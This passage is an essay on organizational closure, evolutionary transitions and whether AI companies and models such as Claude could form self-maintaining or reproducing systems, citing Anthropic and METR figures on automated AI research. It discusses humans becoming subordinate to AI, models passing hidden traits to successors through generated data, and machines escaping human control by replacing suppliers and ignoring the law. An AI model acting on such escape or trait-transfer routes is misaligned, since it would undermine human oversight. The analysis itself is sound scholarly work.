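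The two tests overlap on regulation, which Bich requires in addition to repair. Beer's model is a useful guide to where regulation might occur in an organization. But Bich requires the regulated system to produce its own regulatory constraints, whereas a hospital could rent its scheduling software from an outside company and still have a coordination function in Beer's sense.

A hospital can therefore pass Beer's test without its ventilators having an intrinsic function. If it receives the same government grant regardless of how many patients it treats, its ventilators are in the same position as the pump in the town with free water, however well the hospital is run.

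## Whether a closed system must also reproduce

An organizationally closed water utility could maintain itself for centuries without producing a second utility. Its pump would still have an intrinsic function, because the definition of closure doesn't require reproduction. But to decide whether several things have become one, many evolutionary biologists ask whether the whole is an evolutionary individual, a unit that varies, reproduces and passes on its traits, so that natural selection can act on it. The utility would fail this test however well it maintained itself.

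### How parts become a new individual

*The Major Transitions in Evolution* (1995), by John Maynard Smith and Eörs Szathmáry, describes the few occasions when life changed how it was organized or how it passed on information. In several of these transitions, things that had reproduced separately began to reproduce only as parts of a larger whole. Genes joined into chromosomes, single cells gave rise to animals and plants, and some solitary insects evolved to live in colonies with queens and workers.

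Reproduction matters here because it affects what selection can favour. A skin cell that divided as fast as it could would leave more skin cells for a while, but they would all die with the animal. The cell's genes are passed on only if the animal has young, so selection favours animals whose skin cells divide when the skin needs them. The parts lose their independence in the process. A gene on a chromosome can't normally multiply on its own, and honeybee workers leave nearly all the breeding to the queen.

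In 2000, the biologist David Queller distinguished two kinds of transition. In a fraternal transition, relatives stay together, as when the descendants of a single cell form an animal. Relatives have similar genetic interests, but the group still needs a life cycle that produces new groups. In an egalitarian transition, unrelated partners combine. They can contribute very different abilities, but each might gain by reproducing at the other's expense, so they must come to reproduce together. A union of people and machines would be more like an egalitarian transition.

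The best-known egalitarian transition produced the eukaryotic cell, the kind that animals, plants and fungi have. Well over a billion years ago, a bacterium came to live inside another microbe, an archaeon. The bacterium's descendants are the mitochondria, which supply most of the cell's usable energy. Human mitochondria have kept only 37 genes, and genes in the cell's nucleus encode nearly all the proteins they need. A human egg contains both a nucleus and mitochondria, so the two pass to the next generation together.

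According to *Host-initiated microbial association leads to stable ectosymbiosis in an ecological model*, selection may act on a pair of microbes even when neither lives inside the other, if their offspring inherit the partnership more often than chance would produce it. Close cooperation alone is not enough. The Hawaiian bobtail squid and its luminous bacteria control each other's activity, but a young squid gets its bacteria from the sea, not from its parents. The squid and its bacteria may therefore form a closed system without reproducing as a pair.

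### People and AI as one individual

In 2025 the evolutionary biologists Paul Rainey and Michael Hochberg asked, in *Could humans and AI become a new evolutionary individual?*, whether people and AI might go through such a transition. They imagine a worldwide AI system that doesn't reproduce but learns from people and influences what they do. The AI would coordinate information and decisions, while people would supply energy and reproduce.

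According to the Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology's *Between Cooperation and Convergence* (2025), the two biologists point to some early signs: AI systems already influence people's careers and choice of partners, and people increasingly rely on them for memory and decisions. But dependence is weak evidence of a new individual. People have depended on cooked food since long before they began farming, yet a family and its hearth are not considered one organism.

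The comparison with the eukaryotic cell is also imperfect, because the archaeon and the bacterium had separate ancestors, whereas people made AI. *Autogenic transitions in individuality* (Rainey, 2026) therefore describes an "autogenic" transition, in which a lineage itself produces a new component that parents then pass on to their offspring. Most new components don't lead to a new individual. An extra copy of a gene remains part of the same organism, and language has changed human evolution without replacing people as the individuals that evolve.

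Transmissible cancers are Rainey's clearest precedent for a new lineage that starts inside an organism. One tumour that dogs pass on during mating descends from the cells of a single dog that lived thousands of years ago. Other transmissible cancers affect Tasmanian devils and shellfish such as clams. The cells of all these cancers multiply and evolve by natural selection long after the first animal has died. However, the tumours became parasites of their hosts, so they are a precedent for a lineage separating from an organism rather than joining a larger individual.

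Rainey's experiments with bacteria are a better precedent for joining. The bacteria make a glue that holds them together in a floating mat. Mutants that don't make the glue save energy, but they weaken the mat until it collapses. In a 2014 experiment, Katrin Hammerschmidt, Rainey and colleagues let a mat leave descendants only if it produced such mutants and the mutants then gave rise to a new mat. These mutants came to function something like seeds, and over the generations the mats became better at producing new mats. The researchers had to impose this life cycle by moving the cells to fresh tubes.

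Rainey calls this sort of outside support scaffolding and thinks human institutions could provide it too. In *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality between humans and AI* (2023), Rainey proposed copying algorithms from parents' AI devices to their children's. Children would then inherit their parents' way of interacting with AI as well as their genes.

### Rainey's three routes

The 2026 paper describes three routes by which AI might become part of such an individual:

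- **Persistent AI:** an AI system lasts indefinitely and influences human evolution, but has no offspring.
- **Replicating AI:** AI systems reproduce, vary and evolve as lineages of their own, and form partnerships with people.
- **Inherited AI:** each child receives an AI system derived from the ones its parents used.

Persistent AI would not create a new individual. Developers can retrain it and keep the improvements, but selection on human–AI composites requires several composites that differ and leave different numbers of descendants. If everyone relied on one worldwide system, there would be only one composite, with no offspring. People would still have children, and the AI would influence which of them had more, as a change in climate might. Rainey allows that a law permitting people to have children only in conjunction with a particular AI system would come closer to meeting the requirement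 for selection. His 2026 paper requires reproduction, which makes it stricter than the 2025 article, whose main scenario was an AI system that doesn't reproduce.

If AI systems replicated, they and their human partners might have conflicting interests, as the partners in a symbiosis do. An AI lineage might spread faster by neglecting the people it worked with, so the partnership would need some way to punish or exclude such lineages.

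Inherited AI is Rainey's clearest candidate for an autogenic transition. It would require only a reliable rule for handing the systems down, with no change to human genes. Parents already pass on phones, accounts and settings. But families' systems would have to stay different from one another long enough for selection to act on the differences. If a company sent every household the same new model each year, whatever one family's system had learned might disappear before the grandchildren could inherit it.

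### Companies with offspring

Rainey thinks businesses may already be well suited to such a change. They vary and compete, but don't ordinarily reproduce. Suppose a water utility put its routines, knowledge, training methods and decision rules into a portable AI system. A copy could then recruit fitters in another town and run a new utility much like the old one. If the most successful utilities produced the most copies, competition would select among combinations of business and AI. Rainey expects workers would then keep their jobs to the extent that they complied with the AI system's routines.

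Companies sometimes have offspring of a kind. Former employees of Fairchild Semiconductor founded Intel and many other companies, and the economist Steven Klepper found that successful early American car makers produced more spin-offs, which also tended to do well. But the founder of a spin-off can take only part of the old company's knowledge. A portable AI system could copy much more of it, and more accurately.

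Even so, the new utility would inherit only the software from its parent. It would hire its fitters from the local labour market, much as a young squid acquires its bacteria from the sea. It might therefore be more accurate to say that the software reproduces and the fitters are part of its surroundings.

Rainey warns that if selection acted on people and AI together, people could end up like mitochondria, essential but subordinate. The archaeon's line gave rise to the nucleus, which controls most of the cell, while the bacterium that became the mitochondrion lost most of its genes. *Dominant contribution of Asgard archaea to eukaryogenesis* reports that early studies found the archaeal genes mainly in the systems that copy and read genetic information. Rainey thinks the part best placed to coordinate information and reproduction would take control, and that having made the AI would not protect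 people.

The history of the cell can also support a more hopeful guess. *Dated gene duplications elucidate the evolutionary assembly of eukaryotes* concludes that many of the genetic changes behind the cell's complexity took place in the archaeal line before the bacterium arrived. The established host kept control, and the bacterium became the mitochondrion. People would be the established host in a human–AI composite, so they might keep control too. One ancient case is too little evidence for either prediction.

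Hochberg told the Max Planck Institute that such a transformation would be "neither anomalous nor necessarily threatening", since earlier losses of autonomy had led to more complex and stable forms of life. But people, unlike mitochondria, might mind being subordinate. The Max Planck Society's *When does a tool become part of an individual?* (2026) stresses that Rainey's paper sets out the conditions for a transition but doesn't predict one. People could also lose control much sooner, because the institutions that Kulveit and colleagues worry about could neglect people without reproducing.

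### Doubts about societies as individuals

Biologists and anthropologists had already applied the theory of transitions to human societies. Nejad Kourki (2025), in *Major transitions in sociocultural evolution*, argues that this is a mistake because societies rarely reproduce. He relies on a distinction between three ways in which selection can favour something:

- **Persistence:** a microbe survives a drought by forming a protective cyst.
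- **Growth:** an aspen spreads across a hillside by sending up new stems.
- **Reproduction:** an animal leaves more offspring than its rivals.

The biologist Daniel McShea holds that only selection through reproduction produces complex adaptations, because it can test many variants at once and build on the best. Human societies, in his judgement, mostly persist or grow rather than reproduce. The Roman Empire, for example, expanded by conquering its neighbours, not by producing many smaller empires. McShea admits that this judgement is impressionistic, since nobody has measured how often societies reproduce compared with organisms.

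He also expects the parts of a new individual to become simpler, as mammals' red blood cells did when they lost their nuclei. People show little sign of this. They also specialize mostly in their behaviour and, unlike red blood cells, can usually change their specialization. A fitter, for example, can retrain as a baker.

The philosopher Kim Sterelny adds that people learn from many others, so a custom often has no clear parent. Richard Michod and Dinah Davison try to avoid such problems by treating groups of traditions, such as those needed to hunt large animals, as the units that evolve. Nejad Kourki replies that traditions are more like an individual's traits than like individuals. The same objection might apply to a company's portable AI system if it only stores the company's way of working.

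Nejad Kourki and Rainey both require the whole to reproduce, so Nejad Kourki's argument doesn't refute Rainey. Nejad Kourki doesn't discuss AI, but his argument is a good reason to doubt that companies meet this requirement now. A utility that buys its neighbours grows but has no offspring. Portable AI could change that, but for selection to build complex adaptations, companies would have to produce many descendants that inherit the differences between their parent companies.

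Shi (2026), in *From evolutionary individuality to cognitive integration*, responds to Rainey and Hochberg by supplementing their theory without refuting it. Shi argues that even if people and AI formed an evolutionary individual, they would not necessarily think as one. To do so, they would have to maintain and revise shared representations of events over time. For example, a person's memories would change the AI system's records, and the records would change how the person later remembered and reasoned. Shi finds no evidence yet of integration this deep. An oak reproduces and evolves without thinking, so an evolutionary individual need not be a cognitive one.

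### Functions that serve the next generation

Organizational theorists don't require a system to reproduce, but they still have to explain the functions of reproductive parts. The standard example is semen. The father's body produces it, but it does little to maintain him. It helps create his offspring, who had no part in producing it. Neither the father nor the offspring seems to meet both the contribution condition and the production condition.

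The philosopher Craig Delancey proposed in 2006 that we need two definitions, one for parts that sustain the organism and another for parts that help produce a new one. Saborido, Mossio and Moreno (2011), in *Biological organization and cross-generation functions*, reply that a single definition is enough if the system includes both parent and offspring. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. An organism changes all the time. If we treated each stage of its life as a separate system, nothing would maintain itself, and even hearts would have no functions.
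2. The stages belong to one system because each passes its organization on to the next through a material connection.
3. A parent also passes its organization on to its offspring through a material connection, since part of the parent's body becomes part of the offspring.
4. Parent and offspring therefore make up one self-maintaining organization over a longer period, and semen helps to maintain it.

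On this view, reproduction is one way an organization maintains itself. Saborido and colleagues therefore don't need to show that the whole species is a self-maintaining system, which would be hard because a species has no clear boundary. They do require a material connection between generations, so for them copying a form is not enough. A utility might meet this requirement if it founded another by sending it some of its own fitters and pumps, but it would not if it only emailed its manuals.

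Artiga and Martínez, in *The Organizational Account of Function is an Etiological Account of Function*, object that this turns the theory into the kind of historical theory it was meant to replace. Their example is a donkey's semen, which exists because earlier semen helped the donkey's ancestors to reproduce, not because of anything it has done itself. A historical theory explains the semen's function in the same way. What this semen does now therefore seems irrelevant, which is the epiphenomenalism that organizational theorists criticize in the selected-effects theory.

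Artiga and Martínez argue that, to keep the explanation about the present semen, organizational theorists would have to say that a donkey's semen and its father's are literally the same semen. They call this "outlandish". They also point out that hearts help a donkey lineage continue, so if history explains the function of semen, it should explain that of hearts too.

Mossio and Saborido (2016), in *Functions, organization and etiology*, reply that every case of closure involves treating things at different times as the same. The heart helps to maintain the lungs, which a moment later help to maintain the heart. Strictly, this is a chain in time, and it becomes a loop only if we count the earlier and later heart as one. They accept that semen of different generations likewise counts as the same functional part. They also deny that a part needs a record of past success to have a function,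 because it could have a function that it performs only once.

It is much more natural to say that a heart is the same from one second to the next than to say that a father's semen is the same as his son's. But the difficulty also arises outside reproduction. An enzyme molecule may last only hours or days, and its work helps the cell make later molecules of the same enzyme, not remake that molecule. Similarly, when a utility replaces a worn-out pump, the old pump has helped earn the money for the new one. If we reject the reply for semen, we need some other reason to accept closure for enzymes and pumps.

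Artiga and Martínez might answer that history therefore matters for enzymes too. But the two theories still differ on new parts. The first pump of a new design can have an intrinsic function as soon as it starts work in a closed utility, even though it has no history that could give it a selected function.

### Closed or reproducing, both or neither

Closure and reproduction are therefore separate conditions. The table adds a donkey and a single pump to show all four combinations.

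| | Reproduces | Does not reproduce |
|---|---|---|
| **Closed** | Donkey | Mule, some ecosystems, perhaps a firm |
| **Not closed** | Copied program | Pump considered on its own |

A mule is almost always sterile, but it is still organizationally closed, and its heart has the same function as a donkey's. On the selected-effects theory, its testes have the function of producing sperm and fail to perform it, but it is harder to say that they have this function on the organizational account, because there are no offspring to complete the larger system.

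Although the mule doesn't reproduce, its organs evolved through selection on ancestors that did. Reproduction may therefore be necessary for anything as complex as an animal to evolve, even if a particular animal can do without it. A firm can develop a complicated organization without evolving this way, because people can plan it.

An ecosystem such as a bromeliad and its residents may be closed. But when the plant produces a new bromeliad, the spiders and flies that settle there come from various places, so the new community has no single parent. Researchers can impose reproduction on some communities, for instance by using soil from one pot to start several others, much as Rainey's team did with bacterial mats. Without such help, ecosystems rarely have distinct offspring for selection to act on.

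The firm's place in the table is the least certain, because many firms may not be closed. A firm might also move to the other column if it began producing spin-offs regularly, or if portable AI let it copy its whole way of working.

A copied program reproduces in the sense that matters for selection, as long as the copies sometimes differ and pass on their differences. Computer viruses, for example, can spread at different rates. But an ordinary program, like Barricelli's numbers, doesn't maintain the computer it runs on. Its copies also don't form one self-maintaining system across generations, because they share a form but lack the material connection that Saborido and colleagues require.

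## AI systems that help to build and maintain their successors

An ordinary program does not maintain the computer it runs on or write its own next version, but some AI systems now write much of the code for their successors. Claude, the AI model that Anthropic develops and sells, writes most of the company's code, including code for training the next Claude.

People often say that such systems are starting to build themselves, but this runs together three questions:

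- Does an AI company, together with its staff, models, suppliers and customers, form an organizationally closed system?
- Could the machines form a closed system without any people?
- When a model helps to train its successor, is it maintaining itself, reproducing, or helping people to replace it?

A company and its staff could together be organizationally closed even if the company's models wrote no code, just as the imagined water utility was closed although its pump repaired nothing. The share of the work that AI does matters mainly for whether machines could manage without people.

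### The parts of the loop

A language model consists mainly of weights, the billions of numbers that determine how it turns a question into an answer. The weights channel the computation while the model answers and are not changed by it, so they are a constraint in Montévil and Mossio's sense. Training takes weeks or months and changes the weights, so on that time scale they are the product. The constraints on training are the code that adjusts the weights, the data, and the tests that developers use to decide which changes to keep. Chips are a constraint on both training and answering. Electricity is an input, as food is for an organism, but the power stations and cables that deliver it are constraints.

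Money and legal permission fit the definition less well, as water bills did. But a contract or licence can stay the same while it channels payments or building work, and an AI company with neither would have to stop operating.

| Constraint | Who produces and maintains it in 2026 | What would stop if people withdrew |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Training runs that staff and AI agents prepare together | Decisions about what to train next, though existing models would run as long as the hardware did |
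| Training code | Mostly AI at some companies, under human direction | Direction and review, though AI agents could probably go on writing code |
| Data | People wrote most of the original text, and models now generate and process some of the rest | New human writing and expert answers |
| Evaluation | AI systems run many of the tests, but people set the goals | The choice of what counts as a better model |
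| Chips | Designers, chip factories and their suppliers in many countries | Production of new chips |
| Power | Utilities, fuel suppliers and grid crews | Fuel deliveries and grid repairs, and then the power itself |
| Repair | Technicians, with software that detects faults | Replacement of broken chips, cables and cooling pumps |
| Money | Customers, lenders and investors | Payments to staff and suppliers |
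| Legal permission | Legislatures, regulators and courts | Licensing, but also the enforcement that makes a licence necessary |

If people are included, many of these parts plausibly maintain one another. Customers pay for a model's work, and the company spends the money on staff, chips and electricity to run the model and train the next one. Chip makers get much of their income from AI companies, so they may belong to the system too. A legislature probably doesn't belong to it, and neither does a power company that could easily find other customers.

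Money is a weak point. LeMagIT's *90 % du code de Claude est désormais écrit par Claude* (2026), a French report on Anthropic's IPO prospectus, describes a company that became profitable in record time but has enormous infrastructure commitments and large customers that may leave. A company that had to borrow indefinitely from lenders who didn't need it would be more like the newspaper that a rich owner keeps alive.

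A political backlash against AI could also lead to broad bans on new data centres, according to the Institute for Progress' *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D*. AI companies might restrict themselves too. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) discusses a proposal by OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, for common limits that each company would promise not to cross until it could understand and monitor its models well enough.

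If the links hold, Claude has an intrinsic function in Anthropic for the same reason the pump has one in the utility, because its work brings in money that pays for its upkeep. Unlike the pump, which a repair crew maintains, Claude also does part of the upkeep.

### How much of the work AI does

Anthropic has published the most detailed figures. *When AI builds itself* (Anthropic, June 2026) reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code added to the company's codebase in May, up from a few percent before February 2025. The figure covers lines that went into production and that Anthropic could trace to Claude. In its October 2026 prospectus, the company put Claude's share of code contributions in September at over 90% and said that engineers each contributed more than 45 times as much code per day in the third quarter as in 2024. Montoro (2026), in *Claude escribió más del 90% del código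 de Anthropic en septiembre*, points out that the prospectus doesn't define a contribution or specify how much of the code people edited before using it. The two percentages may therefore measure different things.

Progress doesn't necessarily increase in proportion to the amount of code written. A writer on the blog of Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, guessed that engineers might be less than twice as productive even if AI wrote 90% of their code, because AI makes it easy to produce code of little value. In a March 2026 poll of 130 Anthropic researchers, however, the median estimate was that they produced about four times as much with the company's best model as they would have without AI. Anthropic suspects the true figure was somewhat lower.

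Writing code is only part of AI research. In September 2026, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* introduced a measure that covers the rest. By this measure, Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. Claude "leads" a task when it completes most of it from a high-level prompt while people supervise (Huamani, 2026, *Anthropic says its model Claude is helping to build the next version*).

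A Chinese news report, IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), describes how Anthropic measured AI's role in its internal work. Anthropic collected about 15,000 tasks from work records, internal messages and other documents from July, and sorted them into 378 detailed types. Claude investigated how people and AI carried out each type, and a separate Claude model rated it on a scale from no AI involvement to full autonomy. More than 90% of the work reached at least the level of collaboration, but none reached full autonomy. The absence of full autonomy is probably the most reliable result, since a model inclined to exaggerate AI's role would have erred towards higher ratings.

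People still do more of the planning than of the work itself. Anthropic studied about 400,000 sessions in which customers used its programming tool, Claude Code, between October 2025 and April 2026. People made roughly 70% of the decisions on what to do but only roughly 20% of the decisions on how to do it.

AI is getting better at deciding what to do in research. For its June report, Anthropic found 129 moments in real research sessions when a researcher had set off in an unhelpful direction, and had its models propose what to do instead. A Claude model that could see how each session ended then compared the proposals with the researchers' choices. It judged the proposals better 51% of the time for the best model in November 2025 and 64% of the time for the best in April 2026. At 127 other moments, when the researcher had chosen well, it judged the models' proposals better only about 20%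 of the time.

The same report describes a project in which Claude agents investigated whether a weaker AI model can reliably supervise a stronger one. Two human researchers had spent about a week on the problem and closed 23% of the gap between the worst and best possible results. The agents closed 97% of it in 800 combined hours. They designed every experiment, but people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules. The result didn't carry over cleanly to full-size models.

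METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, spent eleven weeks between August and October 2026 examining whether AI was speeding up AI development at Anthropic, and interviewed about fifteen of the company's staff. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the scores of Anthropic's models on an index of AI abilities had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) adds that the estimate drops to 1.4 if the analysis includes other companies' models. METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI. Outsiders can't easily assess that judgement because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration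 at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

### Why writing the code doesn't close the loop

As AI takes over more of the work, the remaining human work increasingly determines how fast a company can go. Anthropic cites Amdahl's law, a rule from computing. If AI does a fraction p of the work s times as fast as people would, the whole job speeds up by a factor of

1 / (1 − p + p/s)

If AI does 90% of the work (p = 0.9) ten times as fast as people would (s = 10), the whole job is done about five times as fast. Even if AI did its share instantly, the whole job would be only ten times as fast, because people would still need their usual time for the other tenth. Anthropic says human review of code has already become a bottleneck.

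The size of the human share hardly matters for closure, because a loop of constraints breaks if a single link is missing. If machines did everything except replace worn-out chips, they could work very fast, but only until the chips wore out. So a company in which AI writes 90% of the code isn't 90% of the way to a closed system of machines. How close it is depends on the constraint that would be hardest for machines to maintain without people.

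One could object that a closed system needn't produce everything it relies on. Suppose a model wrote all the training code, and the code trained the next model without help from staff. The weights and the code would then form a small loop, with chips and power as external conditions. They would resemble the two catalysts in Bich's example, which help to produce each other but need the pores of a rock to keep them together. Such a loop might be closed under a literal reading of Montévil and Mossio's definition.

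The software loop would still be a poor case of self-maintenance because it wouldn't maintain the hardware it runs on, just as collisions between billiard balls keep the motion going but don't maintain the balls. The comparison with the pores is also imperfect, since pores don't depend on catalysts but chip makers depend on AI companies' money. If we include everything that both supports the loop and depends on it, we get a larger closed system that contains the chip makers' staff. Machines could replace the people in that system only by doing their work.

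### Chips, power and repair

Much of the work of building and maintaining AI systems is physical. The most advanced chips require lithography machines that only the Dutch company ASML makes, using parts from thousands of suppliers. AI already helps to design chips, but people still run the factories and maintain the equipment. Anthropic lists chip production and the expansion of the power grid among the possible limits on AI progress.

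Meta's 2024 account of training its Llama 3 model shows how much repair a data centre needs. Over 54 days, a training run on about 16,000 chips stopped unexpectedly 419 times, and Meta attributed about 78% of these stops to confirmed or suspected hardware faults. Software dealt with nearly all of them, and engineers had to intervene heavily only three times. But restarting a program on working chips doesn't fix the broken ones, so without technicians the stock of working chips would shrink until it was too small to train a new model.

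Power would probably fail much sooner. Many data centres have diesel generators, but these often have only enough fuel for a day or two. Solar panels and batteries could keep a smaller set of chips running for years, though nobody would clean the panels or replace the batteries.

Robots may eventually do these jobs, but they would have to be very reliable, because a repair usually involves many steps. If replacing a chip took 20 steps and a robot succeeded at each one 96% of the time, it would complete only about 44% of replacements without a mistake. It could probably retry many of the failed steps, but unplugging the wrong cable might cause a new fault. Robots wear out too, so a closed system of machines would also have to build and repair its robots.

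### What training a successor amounts to

When Anthropic copies Claude's weights to new hardware because the old hardware has failed, it maintains the same model. But developers usually train a major successor model largely from scratch, so it may contain none of its predecessor's weights. Most of what carries over is outside the model, in the code, the data and the staff's experience.

An AI model that helps to train a better successor helps to maintain the company, which has to replace ageing products to keep its customers. But it also makes the company more likely to stop using the old model, whereas a heart and the body it belongs to keep each other alive. An organizational theorist could reply that successive models count as the same functional part, like the enzyme molecules that a cell keeps replacing. However, a cell replaces an enzyme molecule with another of the same structure,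 while developers want the next model to be different.

Training is more like reproduction when models pass on their own traits, which they can do to some extent through the data they generate. In a 2025 experiment, Alex Cloud and colleagues gave a model a preference for owls and had it write lists of numbers. A second model trained on these lists came to prefer owls too, though the lists never mentioned them. This worked only when the two models had started from the same or very similar weights, so the effect may be weak in a successor that developers train from scratch. Ordinary text can still pass on more obvious traits, such as writing style. But if a company mainly improves one line of models, that line looks more like the persistent AI among Rainey's three routes than like a population with offspring.

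### The case against autonomous machines

In *Could Machines Develop Autonomous Agency?* (2025), Soto and Sonnenschein, two biologists in the organizational tradition, argue that AI is unlikely ever to have agency of its own. An autonomous agent, in their sense, maintains its own organization and changes its surroundings for its own benefit. They say that an AI system couldn't maintain or reproduce itself or make its own hardware, and that any goal it appears to pursue belongs to the people who created it. They also ask who would judge whether its actions had succeeded. When a model is tested, someone else sets the standard, whereas an animal that finds no food fails by the standard of its own survival.

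The point about hardware is the strongest part of their case, and it is true of today's machines. But like Nicholson's point about repair, it depends on what machines can do and on considering them separately from their maintainers. Soto and Sonnenschein also argue that function in a living thing is inseparable from its particular materials, whereas software is independent of its hardware. This argument would apply even to machines that built their own chips, but it isn't clear why it should rule out self-maintenance. A program that could run on another computer might still help to maintain the one it runs on, and Montévil and Mossio's definition doesn't specify any material.

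Their argument from history has a similar weakness. Unlike flames, organisms have a history because they come from earlier organisms. AI models now have something like this history, since each version of Claude helps to produce the code and data for the next.

Connor and Defant (2026), in *The Minary Primitive of Computational Autopoiesis*, call neural networks "fundamentally allopoietic", Maturana and Varela's term for systems that produce something other than themselves. Training compares a network's outputs with an external standard and adjusts the weights to reduce the error, so the network's organization comes from outside. Connor and Defant propose a program, Minary, that learns differently. It contains several "perspectives" that all receive the same signal x. Leaving out the program's memory of earlier rounds, perspective i responds with

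r_i = x − C_i

where C_i is its fixed competence. It then learns from the difference between the average response and its own. If C̄ is the average competence, this difference is

(x − C̄) − (x − C_i) = C_i − C̄

The signal x cancels out, so it has no effect on what the perspectives learn. Connor and Defant argue that this makes the program organizationally closed. But being unaffected by an outside signal doesn't mean that the program maintains itself. Connor and Defant set the competences in advance, and nothing in the loop produces or repairs the program.

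*Conscious Enactive Computation* (Estrada, 2018) gives a more general defence of computers. It starts from Froese and Ziemke's distinction between behavioural autonomy, which a dishwasher on a timer might have, and constitutive autonomy, which requires a system to build itself. Computers seem to have only the behavioural kind. However, Estrada suggests that the more basic kind of closure is a path that returns a system to an earlier state, as when an organism recovers from a disturbance. Computers follow such paths all the time, but so does water that freezes and thaws, one of Estrada's own examples, and thawing does not produce or maintain the water. Closure in this sense is too common to explain why a heart has a function.

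### The case for full automation

People who expect full automation can accept most of what Soto and Sonnenschein say about present machines, but they argue that AI will take over the remaining human jobs as it has taken over programming. Anthropic points out that AI research rarely depends on sudden insight. Most progress comes from making something larger, seeing what breaks and fixing it, which Claude already does well. One recurring test measures how much faster Claude can make a small training program run. Its average speed-up rose from about 3 times in May 2025 to about 52 times in April 2026, while a skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach 4 times. Judgement about what to study may be just another skill that AI lacks at first and later acquires.

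Recent outside assessments give this argument some support. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) finds it plausible that Anthropic's models of July 2026 had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research, though METR agrees that the risk of catastrophe from them was low. METR also finds no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, infers from a naive extrapolation that full recursive self-improvement may be less than a year away. Anthropic uses this term for AI that can design and develop its own successor without people.

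The argument can also extend to the physical rows of the table. People make chips, deliver fuel and replace cables by ordinary physical means, and none of these jobs requires a human body in principle. More capable AI could help to design robots that do them, and Anthropic thinks robotics might advance quickly once AI can improve itself. If machines eventually maintained every constraint they needed, the definition of closure would give us no reason to exclude them.

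Machines' need for money and legal permission keeps people involved only as long as people can withhold both. A machine can't license itself, but a licence matters only while somebody enforces the law, and suppliers need paying only while they have people to pay. A system of machines that had replaced its human suppliers and could ignore the law would need neither money nor a licence. Kulveit and colleagues fear that people may lose the ability to withhold money and permission.

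The weakest step is from the laboratory to the rest of industry. An AI system that could do all of Anthropic's research would still need somebody to make chips and run power stations. Anthropic accepts that recursive self-improvement wouldn't by itself immediately change industrial production. It might bring that change sooner, but how much sooner depends on how quickly people or machines can build factories and robots.

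It is also uncertain how soon even the research will be automated. Mowshowitz allows that the estimates could be wrong or progress could hit a bottleneck. Anthropic gives no date, but it thinks its evidence points towards a future in which AI does much of the development while people still choose the direction and judge the results. If the trends continue, AI could plausibly go on to design its successors by itself, in Anthropic's view. The company also considers progress unlikely to level off, though it admits that more computing power and data might not produce good judgement.

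More measurements may not settle whether AI research will accelerate or level off. CSET's *When AI Builds AI* explains that experts on each side make different assumptions about how the research works, so they can interpret the same data differently. The measurements are also becoming harder to make, as Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*.

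A closed system of machines would probably take longer to achieve than automated research. A new chip factory usually takes several years to build, and existing ones depend on human technicians and suppliers. Unless AI found much faster ways to build and equip factories, people would still maintain its hardware for some time after it surpassed them at research.
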